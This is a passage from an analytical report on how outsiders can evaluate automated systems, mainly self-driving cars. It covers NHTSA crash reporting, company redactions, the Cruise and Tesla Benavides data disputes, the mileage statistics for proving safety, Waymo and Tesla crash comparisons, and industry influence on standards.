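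Cleland and colleagues urge such programmes to use that buying power to get good independent evidence. If a programme refused to buy untested software, the established company in the example would have an 80% chance of keeping its sales if it took the test and no chance if it declined, whereas now its sales are certain if it declines. The programme could also pay for adapting the software, or let companies run it in a secure cloud service, so that the expense did not shut out small firms with good products. Lowering the expense would also let buyers infer more from a refusal. In the cost model, cutting the cost of disclosure from 30 to 10 lowers the average quality of the products that stay silent from 30 to 10.

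## What self-driving companies keep secret, and the disputes over it

Unlike a screening programme, which can refuse to buy software that nobody has tested independently, pedestrians can't refuse to share a street with a driverless car. They depend on what regulators find out about it, and regulators depend on the company, because often only the car recorded what happened.

### The records an outsider would need

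A self-driving car stores video and other sensor readings, the objects its software detected, and the path it planned. These logs can show whether the car detected a pedestrian and what it did next. The company also knows which software version was running, how far its fleet has driven and on which kinds of road, and how often remote staff had to help a stuck car. It tests the software in simulated traffic and may write a safety case for the vehicle.

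In the United States, access to these records is roughly as follows:

| Record | What it could show | Do regulators see it? | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor logs | What the car detected before a crash | On request, after a crash | Rarely, mostly through lawsuits |
| Software version | Whether a fault affects cars now on the road | Yes, in crash reports | Only if the company allows it or a recall names it |
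| Miles by road type | How often crashes happen on similar roads | On request | Some totals, seldom by road type |
| Remote-assistance records | How often the car cannot cope alone | California sees some, NHTSA on request | Little |
| Simulation results | How the software handles rare dangers | If they ask or the company offers | Results the company selects |
| Safety case | Why the company thinks the risks are acceptable | Parts, in California permit applications | Usually a summary at most |

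NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, can order a company to file reports or answer specific questions. It can therefore obtain most of what self-driving companies keep secret, but it has to know what to ask for. European authorities see more before a car goes on sale, but the public may not see that information, as with the Dutch approval of Tesla's FSD Supervised.

### The federal crash-reporting order

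NHTSA learns about many crashes through Standing General Order 2021-01, which it first issued in June 2021. The order applies to companies the agency names (106 in 2026). It covers driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a human stays attentive, and automated systems such as Waymo's, which do all the driving in at least some conditions.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a company to report a qualifying crash if the driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. The 30-second window includes crashes in which the driver took over at the last moment, but it also means that a report does not prove that the system was driving or that it caused the crash.

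The third amendment took effect in June 2025 and relaxed several requirements:

| Crash | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | Report in one day, update in ten | Report in five days |
| Air bag goes off | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed, automated system | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed, driver assistance, nothing worse | Five days | No report |
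| Minor crash, automated system | Monthly report of every crash | Monthly, with exceptions |

Under the main exception for minor crashes, a company does not have to report a crash if another vehicle hit its car and the damage was probably $1,000 or less. The amendment also ended duplicate reports of the same crash by several companies.

NHTSA's reason for dropping the one-day deadline is convincing. Its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that companies had to keep staff available at weekends to meet it, while the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. Dropping the tow-away reports is harder to defend. Consumer Reports objects in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that a car using driver assistance can now crash badly enough to need towing without anyone telling the agency. NHTSA says it kept the kinds of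 report that had most informed its investigations.

The saving to companies is modest. NHTSA estimates that all reporting under the order now takes 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319, and costs about $2.4 million in labour. That averages about $22,000 for each of the 110 companies the agency expects to report.

The order remained in effect into late 2026 without further changes. In May, NHTSA announced in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it would keep the order in its current form for now and planned to turn it into a regulation. Unless NHTSA replaces it sooner, the current version runs until April 2028. The Trump administration was also working on safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

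NHTSA rejected several requests to collect more data. It will not require companies to report near-misses or their fleets' total mileage, because it uses its crash-reporting order as an early warning of defects and can ask for mileage when it investigates. That is reasonable for the agency, but it means the public gets crash counts and can't calculate crash rates from the same data.

NHTSA also refused to require independent verification of the reports, arguing that this would add to companies' work and delay urgent information. An outsider could avoid the delay by checking a sample of reports after companies file them. For now, the agency compares the reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints.

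Companies can also fail to report a crash because they do not know about it. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one from social media two weeks later, and of the other when federal investigators called after a month. Its cars sent back data so that Ford could evaluate the system, but Ford had not designed that link to transmit crash information. Consumer Reports wants companies to be required to look for crashes wherever they have the technical means, but NHTSA left the rule as it was.

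### What companies may black out

A company can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA publishes the rest, except for personal details. It gives companies no assurance of privacy for the fields it publishes, which matters under the Supreme Court's *Argus Leader* ruling on government records.

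To claim confidentiality, the company ticks a box beside the field. In the written account, it must also bracket the words it wants to hide. It then sends NHTSA a letter and a certificate supporting the claim. NHTSA can reject the claim, but unless it does, the monthly public data leave out the information. State governments can't see it either, so a state road authority may know that a car crashed on its roads without knowing the company's explanation.

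Tesla has usually withheld its written accounts of driver-assistance crashes, including fatal ones, while Waymo has usually left its accounts readable. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. The public can learn that the cars were stationary, but Tesla blacked out the reasons. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raised the same problem with three further reports. Journalists have begun keeping their own tallies, such as *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026).

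Tesla has been more open about its robotaxis in 2026. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces Tesla's account of a September incident in Dallas, in which a car hit a pothole at about 29 mph near roadworks and a passenger reported seeking medical care. In July, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that one of four new Tesla filings concerned a collision that happened while a remote operator was in control. Neither disclosure seems to have given competitors anything valuable, which weakens the case for withholding entire accounts of driver-assistance crashes.

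An account of why a car stopped could contain a trade secret, such as how the software decides that an object is a hazard. Tesla could mark only that part as confidential. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details deserve protection, but argues that the facts of a crash on a public road should rarely count as confidential. NHTSA replied that it must follow federal law and would keep reviewing what companies have marked as confidential. For the two stopped cars, the redaction may protect competitive information, but it also hides a safety fact, because other drivers have an interest in knowing why a car might stop in front of them.

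### Waymo's permit application

Waymo has been more protective of how its cars and staff work than of what happens in individual crashes. In early 2021 it applied to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit to deploy autonomous vehicles on public streets. It marked the application and its answers to the DMV's follow-up questions confidential.

That October, the DMV told Waymo that someone had requested the records under California's public records law. Waymo supplied a redacted version. The requester challenged some of the redactions, and in January 2022 Waymo agreed to release some of the redacted material. The DMV said it would have to release the rest unless a court stopped it, so Waymo sued.

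CleanTechnica's *Waymo Sues The California DMV To Keep Driverless Crash Data Secret* (2022) reports that the dispute covered Waymo's emergency backup system, how its cars handle certain driving conditions, and how the company assesses and fixes the causes of collisions. The title's phrase "crash data" is misleading, since the records came from a permit application. But the part about collisions would have helped an outsider judge how well Waymo learns from its mistakes.

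In *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), Waymo argued that the records described methods it had developed over years and that competitors would benefit from them. The Sacramento County Superior Court agreed and issued a preliminary injunction against releasing the records unredacted. California law lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it unless secrecy would conceal fraud or "otherwise work injustice", and the judge had no evidence of either.

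The judge also heard no opposing argument, because the DMV did not oppose the injunction and the requester never appeared in court. Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) considers this a key factor in the outcome. The ruling is therefore little guide to what would happen if a safety group contested the redactions line by line. Engadget's *Court rules that Waymo can keep its robotaxi emergency protocols a secret* notes that some of the hidden passages may have been safety details that could answer the public's concerns.

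Waymo's secrecy probably kept useful information from both its rivals and the public. A competitor could learn from the design of an emergency backup system, and so could a fire crew that has to deal with a stopped car. The DMV, however, had the full text when it considered the permit.

### Cruise's missing 20 feet

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, did not mention in its report to the regulator that one of its driverless cars had dragged a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing against a red light and knocked her into the Cruise car's path. According to prosecutors, the car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (Local News Matters, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

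Cruise filed the crash report that the federal order required but left out the dragging. The video it first gave California regulators ended when the car first stopped, according to CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty*. ArcaMax reports that employees later provided video showing the rest.

The DMV revoked Cruise's permit to carry passengers without a driver, and the company suspended driverless service nationwide. Newsday reports that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. Under the consent order, Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four that lacked necessary details about what the driving system had done. It had to give the agency regular figures on its operations, including miles driven, which companies do not have to report under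 the crash order.

Two months later, prosecutors in a criminal case announced that Cruise had accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise paid $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it keeps to the terms. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* reports that officials gave Cruise credit for investigating promptly and offering to cooperate after the false report.

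Cruise could have told NHTSA everything and asked it to keep the sensitive parts confidential, so fear of competitors can't explain the omission. The missing fact was a serious safety failure, because software that can't detect a person under the car may move the car again the next time it happens.

The case also shows how much the crash-reporting order depends on companies' honesty. Police reports and news stories may reveal that a crash was worse than a company admitted, but they can't show what the software detected or why the car moved. The two fines totaled $2 million, a small sum for a company backed by General Motors. Losing the permit was a far heavier penalty, and California could impose it only because the cars needed the state's permission to operate.

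### The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

Tesla faced a dispute over records that neither the police nor the victims could get. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the vehicle, and badly hurt her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

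Immediately after the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", data showing what its cameras had detected. Tesla's servers confirmed receiving it, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. Thadani and Siddiqui trace what happened to the two copies in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*.

About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data for him but said it was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the computer that held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it.

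The victims' lawyers spent years asking Tesla for the snapshot, and the company said it did not have it. In 2024 the lawyers got the computers back from the police and hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who was experienced in recovering data from damaged Teslas. He found the data within minutes in a copy of the computer's memory, along with a record that Tesla had received it on the night of the crash.

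Tesla then said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. That is hard to reconcile with testimony from one of its engineers that somebody at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" and denied that it had hidden anything. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that the failure was intentional, but ordered Tesla to repay the victims for what they had spent recovering the data.

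The hacker turned the data into a video for the jury. It showed the car detecting the parked vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla said the video proved that McGee could have reacted if he had been watching the road. The victims' lawyers said it showed that the car had detected the obstacle and failed to warn him that the road was ending.

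In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". Tesla asked for a new trial and called the dispute irrelevant. Bloom denied the request in February 2026, ruling that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

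Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict. The Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending and summarises the groups' objections, which concern product liability and the size of the punitive award. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, also wants the verdict overturned or, failing that, punitive damages limited to three times the compensatory award. That limit would cut punitive damages to about $130 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensatory award. A decision on these points might settle little about a company's duty to hand over crash data.

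Tesla said it couldn't find the snapshot and had no copy. It did not claim that the data was a trade secret. The police had kept the car's computer but relied on Tesla to read it. Investigators and the victims' families went without a central piece of safety evidence for about five years. A duty to preserve the data and give the police a readable copy would have avoided most of the dispute. US rules already require carmakers to make a tool available for reading ordinary crash recorders, which store measurements such as speed and braking, but those rules do not cover camera images or the software's decisions.

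Outsiders may find it harder to recover such data in future. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has tightened access, and that he couldn't extract the data if the same crash happened today.

### Newer investigations

When companies report crashes, the regulator can act without making everything public. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, which tests autonomous cars in Texas, after identifying 16 crashes. All the cars had a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* reports that the agency cited cars changing lanes into other vehicles and failing to stop for slow or stationary ones.

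Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August. The public recall record lists the first corrected software version, a detail the company could have asked to keep confidential in a crash report. Avride also said that its incidents per mile had steadily fallen, but nobody can check this from the federal crash data because they don't include mileage.

The latest dispute is over Tesla's evidence that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, meets federal safety standards. Tesla certified that the car met every applicable standard, and US rules did not require it to submit the supporting data before putting the car on the road. On 3 September 2026 it began carrying passengers in a few Cybercabs in Austin, and NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency is examining the technical data behind the certification and how far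 Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply. NHTSA can demand that data, but Tesla can ask it to keep any trade secrets confidential.

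## Whether crash records and road tests can replace inspection of a self-driving system

The first Cybercabs had no crash record to judge them by when they began carrying passengers. Waymo's cars, by contrast, have driven hundreds of millions of miles without a human at the wheel. Smart Cities Dive quotes Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, as saying that people should judge such technology by data from millions of miles, not by a single viral video. If those data are good enough, outsiders may not need access to the system.

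### How many miles it takes

Suppose that r people die per mile of human driving. If a driverless fleet were exactly as dangerous, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be about e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, it must drive far enough without a death to bring that chance down to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. At the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance is 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not prove such cars safe before their release.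 *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a higher death rate of 1.34 for 2022, which would lower the requirement to 224 million miles.

Waymo has driven this sort of distance by carrying customers. It reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, up from just over 220 million in March. At that pace of nearly 4 million miles a week, the total would have reached about 360 million by early December.

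The formula assumes that nobody has died, however. At least two people were killed in 2025 in crashes involving driverless Waymos, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, Arizona. In both cases someone else ran into the Waymo, but the human death rate also includes crashes regardless of fault. Each death increases the distance needed:

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed, at 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed, at 2.2 per 100 million |
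|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

The higher rate comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. In the cities where Waymo operated, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding motorways. A fatal crash between two cars counts twice, once for each driver. This is the right way to count for comparison with a single fleet, since a crash between a Waymo and another car counts against Waymo too. But the rate of 2.2 may be too high for Waymo's routes. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the study were on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slow crashes kill fewer people.

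With two fatal crashes in 360 million miles, Waymo would pass at the higher rate and fail at the lower one. Waymo says it has not driven enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it doesn't publish a separate count of deaths.

Proving that a fleet is safer than human drivers can take much longer, depending on how much safer it is. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% lower than human drivers' would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating any improvement. A fleet with an 80% lower death rate would need about 580 million miles, which Waymo could reach around the start of 2028. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so evaluators can draw conclusions about injury rates from a fleet's crash record much sooner.

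### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's own comparison, through June 2026, shows large reductions:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo crashes, against the number expected of humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | About 3, against 58 |
| Air bag goes off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | About 80, against 437 |
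| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | About 183, against 1,024 |

Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, 96% fewer than the roughly 404 that human drivers would have had. The smallest percentage reduction was in front-to-rear crashes, which were 48% lower (88 instead of 169), partly because a careful car can still be hit from behind.

Waymo's staff did this analysis using methods they had published in peer-reviewed journals. The comparison group is everyone driving a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the same areas, with more weight on the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Anyone can download the mileage and a list of the crashes and repeat the calculation, but only Waymo can confirm the mileage.

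The IIHS study is more independent. Teoh and colleagues examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. In those years companies had to report even very minor bumps to NHTSA, while human drivers often reported nothing, so the researchers read the written account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. They counted 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

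Even Teoh and Kidd's study relied on Waymo for the mileage and on the companies' own accounts of the crashes, some of which were redacted. Teoh and Kidd had also written a checklist of research methods with Waymo staff. Neither fact discredits the result, but no outsider controlled the evidence used in the study.

The size of the reduction depends heavily on the human comparison group. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found 35% fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the city's weaker result. IIHS calculated the human rate across the whole urban region, including Oakland, and found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo focused on the busy streets it uses, added an estimate for unreported crashes, and got a human rate of 6.71.

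In a comparison deliberately unfavorable to Waymo, its rate for all reported injuries, 0.67, is still 55% lower than the IIHS rate for human drivers across all four cities, 1.49. The periods and cities don't match exactly. Waymo's advantage is probably real, but its size is less certain than the published percentages imply.

### The insurance-claims study

Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't rely on police reports. Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo to compare its liability claims with those of human drivers. People make these claims when they think the other driver was responsible. Human Progress reports that over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, while human drivers would have had 78 and 26. These are reductions of 88% and 92%. Because there were only two injury claims, the true reduction in injury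 claims could plausibly be as low as about 72%.

The figures for human drivers came from more than 500,000 claims across 200 billion miles of driving. Waymo (2024) still found reductions of 86% and 90% compared with drivers of recent vehicle models, so modern safety features explain little of the gap.

The authors included employees of both companies. One co-author, Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, told NBC Bay Area that claims are not a perfect measure because insurers pay out for reasons other than responsibility. Both injury claims were still open. An earlier study of 3.8 million miles found no injury claims, but *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) pointed out that the earlier study had to estimate how far the insured human drivers travelled. An outsider would need Swiss Re's private records to check such an estimate.

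### Roads, unreported crashes and empty cars

Critics object that Waymo chooses where it drives, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed to its use of pre-mapped urban roads. Both crash comparisons partly address this by excluding motorways from the human figures, and Waymo also adjusts for neighbourhood. Neither comparison can adjust for time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. The missing adjustment may put Waymo at a disadvantage, since 41% of its crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. Waymo's results also don't cover snow or its more recent driving on motorways.

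Waymo's correction for unreported human crashes is another possible weakness. It uses a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, which may be wrong for a particular city. Without the correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%.

The companies' written accounts are a bigger concern for the IIHS method. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort the federal crash reports and found that many accounts leave out facts recorded elsewhere on the same form. Of 512 crashes in which the form named a police agency, the model classed 240 as too minor to report, almost always because the account didn't mention the police. Teoh and colleagues found signs of police involvement in 16% of the crashes they had excluded as minor. If the same share of Waymo's 308 excluded driverless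 crashes were counted, its crash rate would be 44% below the human rate instead of 68%. That is close to a worst case, because police sometimes attend crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported.

A robotaxi with nobody inside has fewer people to injure, and about half of the Waymos in the IIHS study's 64 crashes were empty. Jang found that 28% of driverless-car crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of crashes with human drivers. The share was 44% for driverless cars with someone aboard, so empty cars account for about two-fifths of the gap. Waymo replies that air bags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and its air-bag crashes fell by as much as its injury crashes. That answers the objection well for crashes overall, but empty seats still lower the injury figures somewhat.

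Comparing Waymo with the average human driver shows whether replacing today's drivers would reduce crashes. Some people think this standard is too low, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues accept that beating it does not make a car "safe". A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would require knowing how many miles such people drive, and no public source records that.

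### New software and rare failures

Waymo pools crashes from every version of its software. It argues that separating them by version would leave too few to analyse, and that most of the driving is recent (more than 80% of its miles date from 2025 or later). But the company can release a new version at any time, and the pooled record would cover only earlier ones.

Crash records would expose a worse version of the software sooner for some kinds of crash than for others. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo should have about five air-bag crashes a month. If a faulty update doubled that to ten, the company or NHTSA would have reason to suspect a problem within a month or two. Crashes with serious injuries happen about once in 90 million miles, or roughly twice a year at the present pace, so a doubling could go unnoticed for years.

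A crash rate can also hide a specific, correctable fault. When a Cruise car failed to detect a woman underneath it, the failure counted as one crash in the statistics, but engineers with the sensor logs could see that the same failure might happen again. Inspection can find such faults before anyone is hurt, if the inspectors know what to look for.

Most companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues could do so only for Waymo. Jang compared the types of crash instead of their frequency. For every 100 fairly serious crashes in which a driverless car was hit from behind, there were about 12 in which it hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers, the two types are equally common. This method can include every company, but a company whose mix of crashes looks good could still crash too often. Jang's comparison also relied mostly on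 Waymo, which accounted for 79% of the driverless crashes.

Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage by month and location, and to record more crash details in standard fields instead of written accounts. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The evidence supports that claim for Waymo, but it is little help to a regulator judging a newcomer that has driven 100,000 miles. For that company, the regulator has to rely mainly on inspection and staged tests.

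### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla has published safety figures since 2018, but they compare different kinds of driving. For the third quarter of 2024, it reported one crash per 7.08 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 1.29 million miles in Teslas driven without it. It put the US average at one per 670,000 miles, which makes Autopilot look about ten times safer than ordinary driving.

People use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are less frequent per mile. Teslas are also newer than the average car, and their drivers differ from the average driver. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, tried to correct for some of these differences using Tesla's earlier reports. Teslas on Autopilot had a 43% lower crash rate than Teslas without it, but the difference shrank to 10% once he allowed for motorway driving. Adjusting for the age of Tesla's drivers would have raised the reported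 crash rates by 11%.

Tesla's figures and the national ones may also cover different crashes. Tesla counts crashes in which an air bag or another active restraint goes off, while the national figures are based on police reports. NHTSA noted in 2024 that air bags go off in only about 18% of police-reported crashes. If human drivers have a police-reported crash every 670,000 miles, they have one in which an air bag goes off about every 3.7 million miles. This adjustment would reduce Tesla's tenfold advantage to about twofold, before any correction for the type of road.

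In November 2025 Tesla began publishing separate figures for FSD Supervised. They show about 5 million miles per major collision, compared with roughly 700,000 for the average US driver. But they measure a human and a computer working together. A driver who brakes in time prevents a crash that the software might have caused, so the figures can't show how safely the car would drive alone. Waymo's driverless miles don't have this problem. Tesla could settle much of the argument by releasing its crashes and mileage by type of road, as Waymo does by location.

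### Testing cars that anyone can buy

Outsiders can test Tesla's cars without the company's data by buying one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has bought and crash-tested cars for decades, and in March 2024 it published its first ratings of partial automation, its term for driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot. Of the 14 systems it rated from nine carmakers, one, from Lexus, was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor, including both of Tesla's.

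The institute rated the safeguards against inattention, not how well each car drove. It did not need the software's code to do this. Its staff checked whether a car detected that the driver was looking away or had both hands busy, how quickly its warnings escalated, and what it did if the driver never responded. They also checked whether the system would work with the seat belt undone.

The carmakers reacted fairly mildly. BMW said it respected the institute's work but had a different philosophy of monitoring drivers. Mercedes-Benz said it took the findings seriously, and General Motors pointed out that its system had come second. The test used Tesla software from before a December 2023 recall that added more warnings, so Tesla's rating was partly out of date when it appeared, but anyone with the updated car could repeat the test.

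In July 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes, based on crash and insurance records for Nissan and BMW cars with and without it. The analysis required no permission to inspect the software, but it did require enough cars on the road to produce a record.

In July 2025, the Chinese car website Dongchedi, which began as part of ByteDance, worked with the state broadcaster CCTV to test how 36 models drove in 15 dangerous situations, six on a motorway and nine in city traffic. In one, the car ahead swerved away to reveal a stationary vehicle. In another, a dummy wild boar crossed the road. No car passed all six motorway tests. Tesla's Model 3 and Model X passed five each, while several well-known Chinese models passed three or fewer.

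Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, publicised the result and said Tesla had achieved it without local training data, because Chinese law restricts data exports. The Huawei-led carmaking alliance declined to comment on what it called a "so-called test". Chinese viewers questioned whether every car had faced the same conditions, which is a fair concern when people are driving the surrounding vehicles.

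Six results per car are also too few for a reliable ranking. If every model had an even chance of passing each motorway test, about four of the 36 would pass at least five of the six by luck. The failures are more informative than the ranking, because they show that cars on sale can hit obstacles an attentive driver would probably avoid. A carmaker that disputes a failure can repeat the situation under controlled conditions and publish the video.

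Staged tests and crash records make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A tester can create a rare danger without waiting for it to occur in millions of miles of traffic, but cannot tell from the result how often it occurs. A company that knows the tests in advance can also tune its cars to pass them, so the tester needs to keep changing the details.

### Why this does not work for robotaxis or hospital software

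Because Waymo sells rides but keeps the cars, a tester can book a trip but can't take the car to a track, put a dummy in front of it or make sure a second run uses the same software version. Staging a hazard on a public street would endanger other people. A tester would learn very little about crashes from ordinary rides. A thousand five-mile trips would cover 5,000 miles, and at the rate in the IIHS study, the chance of a police-reportable crash over that distance would be less than 1%.

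A tester who buys the same model of car may not get the robotaxi's sensors and software. Testing the robotaxi itself requires the company's cooperation or a regulator that can demand a car. California could in principle require companies to supply a test vehicle as a condition of their permits, and a type-approval authority such as the Dutch RDW can already test a car before it goes on sale.

Hospital software is inaccessible to outside testers for a different reason. Its developer licenses it to hospitals under negotiated contracts and can refuse to supply a university or a journalist. Even with a copy, a tester would need patient scans or records in the right format and a reliable diagnosis for each one. Although a track test can use a dummy as a pedestrian, made-up patients are a poor substitute for real ones when measuring how often the software misses disease.

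## How developers' interests shape evaluation standards

An evaluator who has both the software and enough real cases still has to decide what score is good enough. Companies influence that decision by sending engineers to the committees that write standards, commenting on draft rules, proposing measures of success and paying fees to the agencies that judge their products.

Developers defend their influence on standards mainly by saying that they know the technology best. AdvaMed (2026), the device makers' trade association, cited long experience when it urged the US health department to build on existing risk-based rules and recognised consensus standards. The defence is partly right, because an official who has never built software that reads medical scans may choose a test that measures the wrong thing. But a company that knows where its product fails could also use that knowledge to favour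 tests that would miss the failures.

### Taking part in a standard and weakening it

If a draft standard was strict, companies asked to relax it, and the final version was looser without a good technical reason, that would be evidence that the companies weakened it. A company's seat on the committee does not show this.

The setting of European car emissions rules is a close parallel. The EU limit for nitrogen oxides from diesel cars was 80 milligrams per kilometre, but many cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. In 2015 the European Commission proposed a road test in which new models could emit up to 1.6 times the limit. Carmakers lobbied for a higher figure, and national governments settled on 2.1, which raised the road limit from 128 to 168 milligrams per kilometre. Some allowance was fair because portable measuring equipment is imprecise, but the equipment had not become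 less precise since the Commission's proposal.

Evidence about AI standards is usually weaker. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found that 55% of the members of the European committee drafting technical standards for the EU's AI Act worked for companies or consultancies. That could easily make the standards more favourable to industry, but a head count can't show which clauses would have been stricter without those members.

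Developers' influence is easier to trace in comments on draft rules, because anyone can compare the draft with the final text. In 2025 the FDA received 46 comments on its draft guidance for AI devices. *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, reports that AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA) both asked for a comprehensive revision. MDMA also wanted a second draft and another round of comments. Only the FDA's later text can show whether it granted these requests.

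Device makers also help pay for the FDA's reviews. The current agreement lets the agency collect about $1.8 billion from them over the five years to September 2027. The agency negotiates the fees and its target review times with the industry before Congress approves them. A company can't withhold its fee over a decision it dislikes, and the money pays for reviewers the agency might otherwise lack.

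The review deadlines may matter more than the money. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. Even if the finding is right, it concerns drugs, and a deadline could have the same effect at an agency funded entirely by taxes.

### Choosing the measure

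A company can pass an honest test that measures something of little use to patients. In 1998 the FDA approved the first software to mark suspicious spots on mammograms. Part of the evidence was that the software marked many cancers that radiologists had missed on earlier images. Congress then required Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, to pay extra when clinics used such software, and by 2012 they used it on 83% of US mammograms.

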